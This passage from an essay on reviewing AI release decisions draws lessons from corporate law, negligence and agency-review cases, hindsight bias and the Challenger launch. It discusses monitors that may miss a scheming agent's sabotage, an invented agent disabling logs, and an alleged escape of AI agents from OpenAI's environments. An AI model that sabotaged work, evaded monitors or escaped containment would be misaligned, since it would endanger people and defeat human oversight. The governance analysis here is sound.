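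The ruling alarmed companies, and Delaware's legislature soon let them adopt charter provisions that free directors from paying damages for careless decisions. These provisions are now standard, and Open Casebook doubts that a Delaware court would hold the directors liable on the same facts today. *Van Gorkom* is therefore more useful for its description of an uninformed decision than for predicting what a court would do.

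### The duty to monitor critical risks

An accident can also result from a danger that the board never discussed. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, shareholders sued the directors of a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to resolve claims over illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement and described when directors would be liable for poor oversight. Under the modern test, as the law professor Pierluigi Matera explains in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), directors breach their duty if they fail to set up any system for reporting risks to them, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases the shareholders must show bad faith, which is even harder to prove than gross negligence. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, these claims fail so often that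 an $8 billion case against Meta's directors and officers in July 2025 was perhaps the first involving a public company's director to reach trial.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty where a risk is critical to the business. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. It recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce. The shareholders alleged that the board had no food-safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and that managers had kept warnings from it. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and undergone government inspections. The court let the case proceed because compliance by managers did not show that the directors had tried to monitor safety themselves.

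Two rulings about Boeing show how much the board's own process matters. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash largely as a publicity problem. Delaware's Court of Chancery let the claim proceed in 2021. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of another Boeing jet in flight, and shareholders sued again. By then the board had created an aerospace safety committee, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton in *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The court dismissed the second claim in August 2026. The judge found, in the opinion published by Delaware Courts, that the board had received "copious reporting" on manufacturing risks, much of it unrelated to the causes of the blowout.

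This standard is easy to meet for a board that takes part in safety work at all. The shareholders had pointed to dozens of supposed warnings, but Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) reports that the court left the handling of the risks to the directors' business judgment. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a warning counts only if it clearly signals illegality or impending damage to the company, the directors consciously ignore it, and it closely relates to the harm that follows. An AI developer's board could read every report, respond badly, and still meet this standard. The standard is still useful as a minimum, because a board that never asked for the reports would fail it. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes a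 similar claim that survived a motion to dismiss because Teligent allegedly had no board committee for drug compliance and no formal rules for bringing regulatory problems to the board.

Matera argues that AI changes how directors prove they met this legal standard, but not the standard itself. He writes about companies that use AI to detect risks, but one of his points also applies to developers. If an automated monitor starts raising fewer alerts, directors should ask whether the risk has fallen or the monitor has stopped working.

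### Environmental review

US federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents of a ski resort in Washington State objected that the Forest Service had no complete plan to protect the area's mule deer. The Supreme Court ruled that the law did not require one, because it forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. Once the Forest Service had properly studied the effects, it could have approved the resort even if it expected the whole herd to be lost.

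The case also concerned what to do when nobody can predict the harm. A lower court had said that the Forest Service should analyse the worst case if it could not find out what would happen to the deer. The White House council that oversaw these studies had once required this, but in 1986 it changed the rule to require agencies to examine reasonably foreseeable harms instead. These included unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The Supreme Court accepted the change. The council withdrew its regulations in 2025, but the 1986 rule still suits an AI developer facing deep uncertainty. A reviewer would expect the developer to examine sabotage by a model if experiments had shown how it could happen, but would not expect it to examine every imaginable disaster.

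In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer even more to agencies. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway from Utah's oil fields after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court wanted more analysis of the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court held that courts should give agencies substantial deference on how much detail to include, and that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects. The majority worried that lawsuits had made these studies longer and construction slower and more expensive.

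A developer might cite this ruling to argue that what customers do with its model is a separate matter. The comparison is weak because the federal board had no authority over drilling or refining, whereas a developer can choose who gets access to its model and monitor what many of them do with it.

### Professional negligence

In English negligence law, courts compare a professional with competent members of the same profession. The usual test comes from *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, suffered fractures around both hips during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant. Some doctors used relaxants routinely, while others avoided them because they carried a small risk of death. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if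 other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

This test could allow a profession to excuse its own bad habits. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, addressed the problem in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital with breathing difficulties suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage after a doctor failed to come when a nurse called. The hospital admitted that the doctor should have come, but the doctor said she would not have put a breathing tube into the boy anyway. Five experts thought any competent doctor would have done so, and three disagreed. The Lords held that a judge must check that such opinions have a logical basis, and in particular that the experts weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. They also said a judge would rarely be right to reject the views of competent experts,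 and they ruled for the hospital.

One of the earlier cases the Lords relied on concerned a practice that nearly every property lawyer in Hong Kong followed. A buyer's lawyer would hand over the money once the seller's lawyer promised to send the deeds. After one seller's lawyer disappeared with the money, the judges found the practice negligent because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid.

*Bolitho*'s requirement is especially important for AI because few companies develop the most capable models. If they all use the same weak test for sabotage, a reviewer who only compares the companies will find nothing wrong. The reviewer should also ask what reason there is to expect the test to catch a model that would commit sabotage but was trying to pass.

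### "Hard look" review of agencies

American judges look more closely at the reasons federal agencies give for their decisions. In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. The road safety agency cancelled the rule in 1981, before it took effect. The agency said it could no longer be confident that the rule would save many lives, because carmakers planned to fit almost every car with automatic belts, most of which passengers could detach.

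In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a federal agency's cancellation of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. Under the Court's test, a decision fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that conflicts with the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be put down to a difference of opinion or to expertise. All nine justices faulted the agency for never considering a rule that required airbags alone. Five also thought that it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Because an automatic belt works until somebody detaches it, people who don't bother to fasten ordinary belts would be more likely to use it.

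The court accepted that agencies must often act without firm evidence. But it did not let the agency justify its choice merely by citing "substantial uncertainty", and it refused to supply reasons the agency had not given. Similarly, an AI developer should explain why the evidence supports releasing a model despite the uncertainty, and a reviewer should give little weight to reasons the developer thought of after deciding to release it.

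An agency's decision can survive hard-look review even when its predictions are uncertain. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, also from 1983, the Supreme Court upheld a nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently stored waste would release no radiation into the environment. The regulator had considered and disclosed the uncertainties. The court added that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

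### Decisions by people with a conflict of interest

Delaware judges drop the presumption in directors' favour when the people making a decision stand to gain from it at other shareholders' expense. The judges can then demand "entire fairness", which requires those people to prove that both the process and the price were fair.

In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal used UOP's information to calculate that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment for Signal. Signal offered $21, and UOP's outside directors never saw the calculation. The Delaware Supreme Court found this was not fair dealing. It suggested that the result might have been different if UOP had let an independent committee negotiate. A product team at an AI company would be doing the equivalent if it withheld a worrying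 test result from the people who have to approve the release.

### What courts fear from strictness and from deference

Judges worry that strict review will make directors too cautious. Suppose a project has an even chance of earning a company $30 million or losing it $20 million, for an average gain of $5 million. A director who owns 1 per cent of the company would gain about $300,000 if the project succeeded. If a court could order the director to repay the whole loss, he or she would be risking $20 million for $300,000 and would refuse. Shareholders who invest in many companies would want the project to go ahead, because the gains across many such projects would exceed the losses. William Allen, the judge in *Caremark*, made this kind of argument in another 1996 case, *Gagliardi v. TriFoods*.

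Judges also lack technical knowledge, and they already know the outcome when they review a failure, so outcome bias may affect them. Strict review can also change how organisations work. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, 1990) argues that demanding courts pushed the US road safety agency away from writing new rules and towards recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend but did less for safety. A strict reviewer of AI releases could similarly push developers to run the tests that are easiest to document.

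The danger of deference is that the reviewer may accept a poor decision because its file looks complete. Deciders soon learn which phrases a lenient reviewer accepts, and can then comply on paper with little effort. Reviewers can limit both dangers by following *Bolitho* and *State Farm*, testing the reasoning closely but leaving the final choice to the people responsible for it. This works only if the reviewer understands enough to recognise a bad reason.

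### Why leniency towards boards does not carry over to outsiders

The business judgment rule protects directors from liability to their own shareholders. Those shareholders chose to invest, they share in the profits, and they can sell their shares or spread their money across other companies. A worker injured by a robot because of a software flaw did not agree to bear that risk.

Suppose the project above also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $50 billion of damage to other people. The average cost to them is $50 million, ten times the company's average gain. But shareholders can lose only what they invested. If the company is worth $1 billion, the danger costs them at most $1 million on average, so they would still want the project. Directors who serve those shareholders faithfully could therefore approve a project that leaves everyone else much worse off.

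*Caremark* does not close this gap. In the Boeing cases, shareholders sued over the company's losses, and any damages would have gone to the company. Under this duty, harm to the public matters mainly when it costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. But only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce that requirement, and the law protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and not wholly unreasonable.

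Courts have decided little about how these duties apply to AI. According to Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, written by lawyers at Akerman, no final Delaware decision has applied *Caremark* to a failure of AI governance. Shareholders have begun to sue, but mostly over training data. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports that a shareholder sued 13 directors and officers of Google's parent company on November 11, 2026, alleging that they trained AI on pirated works and people's voiceprints. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports a comparable claim against Apple's directors over copyrighted material, but neither suit is about whether a model was safe enough to release.

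Outsiders have had to use other laws. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations ask a California court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege that AI agents escaped from OpenAI's protected environments in July 2026 and hacked an online platform, and that OpenAI did not find out until days later. They also argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. These are allegations, but the choice of law is telling. The plaintiffs rely on unfair competition law rather than on any duty that directors owe to shareholders. (Under strict liability, a court could make a developer pay for harm however careful it had been.)

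### Choosing a standard for an AI release

How strictly a reviewer examines a deployment should depend most on whether its effects can be reversed. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one after publishing its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Even a hosted model can do permanent harm before the developer switches it off, for example by helping someone steal medical records. The reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer could detect and stop a problem before it did serious damage. If not, only the review before release can prevent the harm.

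The reviewer should also be stricter when a deployment could harm strangers, who cannot read the contract, test the product or buy from someone else as business customers can. Environmental review alone would not protect them well enough, because a developer could accurately describe a grave danger and then release the model anyway.

A reviewer without technical training should not try to redo the developer's tests, but can still check whether the conclusions follow from them. Lack of expertise is a better reason to hire independent specialists to examine the tests directly than to trust the developer. In *Baltimore Gas*, the Court deferred to a public regulator, which did not stand to profit from the reactors.

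Nearly every developer hopes to make money from a release, so that motive alone should not trigger entire fairness. The reviewer should look for a more specific conflict of interest, such as a bonus that depends on the launch date, a share sale planned for the following month, or a head of testing who reports to the head of sales. If the reviewer finds one, the developer should have to prove that the process was fair, ideally by showing that people without the conflict saw all the results and could have stopped the release.

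The table applies these considerations to four releases. All of them should also meet the *Caremark* minimum, so that serious warnings reach the board both before and after the release.

| Release | Suitable standard | What the reviewer should look for |
|---|---|---|
| A small update to a hosted chatbot, with no new abilities | Business judgment | The people who approved it had read the relevant test results and had no special stake in the launch |
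| A coding agent for ordinary office software | Professional negligence, with *Bolitho*'s check on logic | Competent specialists would accept the testing, and the developer can explain why it would catch the important errors |
| The same agent, writing code for robots that work beside people | Hard look | The developer gave written reasons before the release, dealt with the evidence on sabotage, and considered alternatives such as human review of safety-critical code |
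| A highly capable model with published weights | Hard look, with the burden of proof on the developer | Independent people saw every result and agreed that the benefits justified a step that nobody can reverse |

The second and third releases involve the same agent, but the standard changes because the agent is used differently. For RobotCorp, the invented robot maker, a supplier's routine testing could be adequate for the payroll system but inadequate for the robots.

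Stricter review takes time, which could be harmful if a developer needs to fix a dangerous flaw quickly. The judges in *Van Gorkom* faulted the directors for acting in haste without a crisis or emergency. A developer closing a security hole that criminals are already exploiting has an emergency, and the reviewer should accept a shorter process followed by a fuller check. A rival's launch date is more like Pritzker's three-day deadline. It puts pressure on the company but does not excuse the board from reading what it approves.

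## Finding out what the deciders knew, noticed and understood

The third step, after choosing how strictly to judge a decision, is to reconstruct how the decision looked to the people who made it. The reviewer needs to know what information reached them, what they paid attention to, and whether they understood the argument they accepted. This is hard after an accident, because everyone now knows which warning mattered. Even without an accident, the written record may be misleading, because people often write it to explain a choice they have already made.

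### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was, so a reviewer may believe the deciders must have foreseen a danger.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. In the first experiment, people read about an unfamiliar event, such as a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave probabilities for four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group did not learn the result, and each of the other four read that a different outcome had happened. On average, people who did not know the result gave a British victory roughly a one in three chance, while those who had read that the British won put it at well over half. False reports had the same kind of effect as true ones.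 The reports also changed which facts people considered relevant.

In the second experiment, people who knew the outcome tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. In the third, people who knew the outcome tried to predict the answers of others who did not. Both groups overestimated how much someone could have foreseen. A reviewer who sincerely tries to ignore what they know about an accident could make the same mistake.

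FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online register of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat these experiments. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people. The size of the bias in any particular review is therefore uncertain, but the precautions take so little effort that they are worth taking anyway.

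When someone grades the decision on the day it is made, to guard against outcome bias, the deciders can also record their own expectations. Each decider writes down how likely they think the main harms are, what evidence supports that estimate, and which objection worries them most. The company stores these notes where nobody can edit them. Suppose a manager at RobotCorp, the invented robot maker, writes that its coding agent has a 2 per cent chance of slipping a dangerous flaw past the checks within a year. If that happens, the note will refute any claim by the manager to have thought it impossible, or by critics that everyone expected it.

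Another precaution is to use reviewers who do not know the outcome. A coordinator gives them a file that ends at the moment of decision, mixed in with files on releases that caused no trouble, so that they cannot assume every case ended badly. This will not work for a famous accident. The coordinator can also give the answer away by choosing documents that seem relevant in hindsight. Fischhoff's *Judgment and Decision Making* cites Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor, which showed how hindsight led people to blame the US Navy commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise. The coordinator should therefore include everything the deciders received in, say, the month before the decision, not only the warnings that proved correct.

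### How people make sense of danger

An accurate record of what the deciders received may not show a reviewer how they understood it. The organisational theorist Karl Weick called this process of understanding sensemaking. *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes it as turning circumstances into a situation that people understand in words and can act on. People seldom wait for a complete picture. They settle on a plausible account, notice the facts that fit it, and often work out their reasons after acting.

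Weick (1993), in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, applied this idea to a wildfire that killed 13 men at Mann Gulch, Montana, on August 5, 1949. A crew of smokejumpers, who reach fires by parachute, expected a "10:00 fire", meaning one they could surround by ten the next morning. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, took time to eat, and one of the men photographed the flames, which seemed to confirm this expectation. The others concluded that the fire could not be very serious, although it looked intense.

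Shortly after 5:40 p.m., Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was 200 yards away, heading towards them. He turned the crew uphill and told them to drop their tools. Then he lit a new fire in the grass ahead of them and ordered them to lie down in the patch it had burned. This made no sense to the men, and they ran for the ridge. Dodge survived in the ashes and two others escaped through a gap in the rocks, but the rest died.

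Weick argues that organisations can be good at making decisions and still fail because they misunderstand what is happening. The crew never considered the escape fire as an option because, by then, nothing in their understanding of the situation could make it seem sensible. An AI company could make a less obvious version of this mistake if its staff expected a routine upgrade. RobotCorp's testers might see the coding agent switch off a log, call it a glitch, and relax because their colleagues seemed relaxed. The minutes would then show a sensible discussion of a software bug. A reviewer should ask what kind of release the staff thought they were dealing with, and what evidence would have changed their minds.

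Weick's study of Mann Gulch covers a single case, and nobody could interview the men who died. Weick relied on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*, for which Maclean did not begin collecting documents until 1976. The study is therefore more useful as a source of questions than as evidence of how often groups fail in this way.

### When the records are part of the explanation

The investigation of the fire shows how unreliable later accounts can be. In 1951 a member of the Forest Service's inquiry team persuaded both surviving crewmen and a ranger to change their testimony about when key events happened. The official time of the deaths, 5:56 p.m., came from one victim's watch, although another recovered watch read 5:42. Nearly 30 years later, Maclean took the two survivors back to the gulch and compared their memories with physical traces of the fire. They remembered what happened after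 they reached safety more accurately than what happened before.

People can also distort a record without meaning to. Whoever writes the minutes knows what the meeting decided and tends to pick out the remarks that led there. This is a serious problem when judging a decision by its process, because memos that seem to show the reasoning may be explanations written afterward. A release memo can be clear and well argued even if its author started it after the launch date was settled.

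The reviewer should look first for documents that people wrote before the decision and for some other purpose, such as test logs, bug reports, chat messages and early drafts. The reviewer can compare the first and last drafts of a risk summary to see which warnings disappeared, then ask who removed them and why. It also helps to interview participants separately, before they reread the final memo.

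### How the shuttle's warning signs became normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and sealed their joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. The second ring in each pair was supposed to hold if the first failed. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the problem with the joints back almost nine years.

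| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened when it should have closed | Marshall engineers objected to the design, but Thiokol did not expect serious problems |
| November 1981 | Hot gas wore away 0.053 inches of a ring on the second flight | NASA left it out of the next top-level flight review |
| December 1982 | Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup | Managers kept citing the second ring as a reason to fly |
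| March 1984 | Analysts put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches | Marshall called this acceptable because a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion |
| January 1985 | The coldest launch so far, at 53°F, had the worst gas leak past a ring | An 18-page analysis became a one-page chart for headquarters, with no mention of temperature |
| April 1985 | A ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | Marshall imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it six times in a row |

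The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, calls this pattern the normalisation of deviance. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, and the organisation officially acknowledged it. Engineers reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had accepted last time. Each review moved the standard a little further from the original design, which had allowed for no damage.

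The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because each safe return made the next flight seem less risky. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every flight had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 38 per cent.

Some engineers never accepted the damage as normal. In July 1985 Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a leak could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October a colleague, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to mark the problem as closed, although nobody had fixed it. When the Rogers Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had written the request, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system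 listed the problem as closed five days before the launch. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, later called the entry an error, but it kept the subject out of the final flight review.

### The night before the launch

On January 27 the forecast temperature for launch time was about 26°F. That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah joined a telephone conference with Marshall's managers in Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the rings and make them slower to seal the joint. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack rather than pushing in a sponge. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he could not. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

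Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued their case again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision to recommend launching.

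Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could. He realised only days later that the burden of proof had switched.

At about 11 p.m. a Thiokol vice president, Joe Kilminster, read aloud from a handwritten page of reasons for launching. Marshall's shuttle manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Kilminster faxed a signed version 45 minutes later. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call ended.

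None of the four most senior launch officials heard about the engineers' objections. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned one of them, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. The Rogers Commission was surprised to learn that nobody had invited a safety representative to the conference. At 5 a.m. Marshall's director, William Lucas, saw the fax and heard that the matter was resolved. He later testified that he believed Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. A reviewer who saw only what Lucas saw would have thought the decision was sound.

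### What a reviewer could have found before the launch

According to the Rogers Commission, the managers considered temperature only for the flights on which a ring had been damaged. On a chart, those seven flights are scattered between 53°F and 75°F with no clear pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged rings |
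|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, any seven of the 24 flights would have been equally likely to be the ones with damage. The chance that those seven would include all four of the coldest flights is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 1 in 300. This overstates the case a little, because the cutoff between cold and warm came from the same data. Still, anyone with a full list of flights could have seen the pattern that night.

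Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley made a fuller estimate in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), using data from the 23 flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. They used logistic regression to find how the odds of damage changed with temperature, then estimated how likely the damage was to make a joint fail catastrophically. The estimated probability of catastrophic failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, which they took as the launch temperature, and at least 2 per cent at 60°F.

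On these figures, waiting for a 60°F day would have removed about 85 per cent of the danger but left a 2 per cent chance of losing the crew. A reviewer should therefore also have asked whether the shuttle ought to fly at all before Thiokol fixed the joint. The people at the conference discussed only what temperature was too cold for a launch. Ebeling had already said that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters, but he told the Rogers Commission that he had not said it "to the right people."

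Nobody could have known the 13 per cent figure on the night. The statisticians who calculated it knew which part had failed, and they had to extrapolate to 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight. It is still fair to expect the managers to have compared all the flights by temperature, because the engineers had already identified cold as the danger.

The reviewer could have found other problems without any statistics. Thiokol's final argument relied on the second ring, which NASA no longer counted as a backup in its list of critical parts. The company had reversed its recommendation in half an hour, with no new tests. The tracking system listed the ring problem as closed while a team was still working on it. These findings would have shown that the stated reasons did not support a launch, although they would not have proved that Challenger would be lost.

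The launch director told the Rogers Commission that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the engineers' advice. The commissioners also thought it "highly unlikely" that fully informed officials would have gone ahead. They may be right, but Fischhoff's second experiment is a reason to be cautious about anyone's account of what they would have done. NASA headquarters had received a detailed briefing on O-ring damage in August 1985, and the flights continued.

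### Misconduct or conformity

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". The House Committee on Science and Technology added that pressure for frequent flights had put productivity ahead of safety, and that Congress shared the blame.

Vaughan also expected to find misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the Rogers Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". She then studied NASA's records and concluded that the managers had conformed to their organisation's ideas about acceptable risk, without breaking rules or knowingly gambling with lives. The commission's findings partly support her, since they accepted that NASA had followed its formal steps for the flight review. One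 senior Marshall manager told the commission that the teleconference was part of an "orderly and normal process".

McDonald took a harsher view. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, his memoir describes some NASA and Thiokol staff being untruthful in the days and months after the disaster. That is a good reason to distrust their later testimony, but people can lie about a decision they believed in when they made it.

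Conformity better explains the years of accepted damage, which involved many people who had nothing to gain from a crash. It explains the last night less well, because the managers overrode a specific objection from their own experts after an important customer complained. The reviewer can find fault with the process without determining anyone's motive, since people who sincerely follow their rules can still fail to examine the evidence. Motive matters more for choosing a remedy. Replacing dishonest managers may help if they caused the problem, but honest successors would probably repeat the mistake if the organisation kept judging new damage by what it had accepted before.

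### Testing whether a decider understands the argument

Lucas had a signed document in front of him but did not know enough to question it. In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues proposed a way to expose that kind of gap before an AI release. The decider writes a Personal Understanding Statement, which claims that they understand enough to make the decision and gives evidence for the claim. It covers four "objects of understanding":

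- the safety justification, meaning the argument and evidence that the system is safe to deploy
- the system in its context, including the people and equipment around it
- the decision itself, including what follows if it is wrong
- the choice of frame, or why this is the right decision to be making at all

Someone could understand the first three fully and still answer the wrong question. The managers at Thiokol, for example, went from asking whether the launch was safe to asking whether they could prove it was unsafe, without choosing to make that change.

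For each object, the decider has to demonstrate five capabilities. The questions below are illustrations for RobotCorp's chief executive.

| Capability | What the decider must do | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Why do these tests show that the monitor would catch sabotaged code? |
| Explain | Put the argument into their own words | How would you explain it to someone who works beside the robot? |
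| Predict | Say what would happen to the argument if something changed | What if the agent writes code faster than staff can check it? |
| Challenge | Find plausible objections and weak simplifications | Where does the argument treat the agent like a human programmer, and is that close enough to the truth? |
| Revise | Say what would have to change for the argument to support the decision | What would you need before deployment if the monitor missed half of the planted flaws? |

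No chief executive can master every detail, so deciders may rely on other people's understanding if they say where they do so and why the trust is justified. They also keep a register of what they do not fully understand, recording how well they understand each item and whether the decision depends on it. RobotCorp's chief executive need not know how the monitor works internally if only its results matter. But the decision does depend on why a monitor that catches planted flaws would also catch flaws hidden by a scheming agent. A chief executive who cannot explain this must learn the explanation, justify relying on somebody who understands it, or refuse to decide.

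The tests are meant to be awkward. A decider might have to defend the argument without help from AI, or find the mistake in a plausible argument an AI tool wrote. Barrett and colleagues also want deciders to record any unease and investigate it. Vague doubts can be worth pursuing, as when some testers felt that a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o was slightly off.

A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks by playing the parts of RobotCorp's experts and deciders, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. They could not make a sound case for deploying the agent as first planned, so they narrowed its use, added controls and changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should invest in further controls and evidence. They also found that nobody had derived the 1-in-10,000 target in their main safety claim, and that the agent might act faster than its overseers could respond.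 Writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding of their own work.

However, nobody took the tests, so there is no evidence yet that people who pass make better decisions. A well-coached executive might also pass without having used the tested understanding when making the decision. The team designed tests for all four objects, but an appendix lists the one for revising the safety justification as "not yet developed". Barrett and colleagues also do not settle how to justify a long chain of trust, such as a chief executive relying on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. For now, the method is more useful as a set of interview questions than as a certificate. The reviewer should ask the questions before the release, because afterwards the decider will have had time to learn the answers.

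### Questions about dissent, missing data and absent people

Barrett and colleagues warn that a safety argument can look coherent because its writers left out awkward facts or smoothed over disagreements among experts. The reviewer should therefore ask who opposed the release at any stage, what they said, and what changed their minds. If nothing did, the reviewer should ask whether the person who gave final approval heard directly from them that they still objected. Silence at the end of a meeting is poor evidence of agreement. When Reinartz asked for objections, Boisjoly and Thompson had just lost the argument in front of their own bosses. It is better to ask dissenters in private, and to ask whether they had to prove the release was dangerous or its supporters had to prove it was safe.

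For every chart and percentage, the reviewer should ask how many cases there were in total and which ones are missing. Suppose RobotCorp examines only the sessions in which the coding agent attempted sabotage and finds that half involved long tasks and half short ones. If only a tenth of all sessions involved long tasks, the agent attempted sabotage nine times as often in long tasks as in short ones, even though the even split makes task length seem irrelevant. The reviewer should also ask which planned tests the developer never ran, and whether customers will use the model in conditions the developer didn't test.

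Finally, the reviewer should list everyone who could have stopped the release and find out what each of them had seen by the time it went ahead. Were the people responsible for safety in the meeting where the release was decided? Was anyone who had raised a concern not invited? Who wrote the summary that senior managers read, and did they want the release to go ahead? If someone with the power to stop the release learned of a serious objection only afterwards, the reviewer should find out who chose not to pass it on and why that seemed reasonable at the time.

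## Checking the options and the rule for choosing among them

Once a reviewer knows what the deciders saw and understood, the fourth step is to check which options they compared and how they chose among them. The same evidence can support opposite decisions, depending on which options the deciders considered and how they weighed good outcomes against bad ones.

### Four ways to respond to uncertainty

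People who cannot forecast well can still make a wrong forecast less likely or less harmful. Simon's 1976 paper lists four ways to do this. He had ordinary firms in mind, but the list also works as a checklist for a model release.

Gathering intelligence includes collecting new data, improving old data and finding better ways to forecast. The developer of RobotCorp's coding agent could plant flaws in code to see how many its monitor catches, or pay outside specialists to try to misuse the agent. For each test, a reviewer should ask what the developer would have done if the result had been bad. If the developer would have released the agent anyway, the test could not have improved the decision.

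Buffering limits the damage when a forecast is wrong. Simon's examples were inventories, insurance and hedging. A developer can keep the previous model ready to switch back to, limit how much work one customer can give the agent, or have people check code before it reaches a robot. Insurance is a weaker buffer here because it pays for a worker's injury without preventing it.

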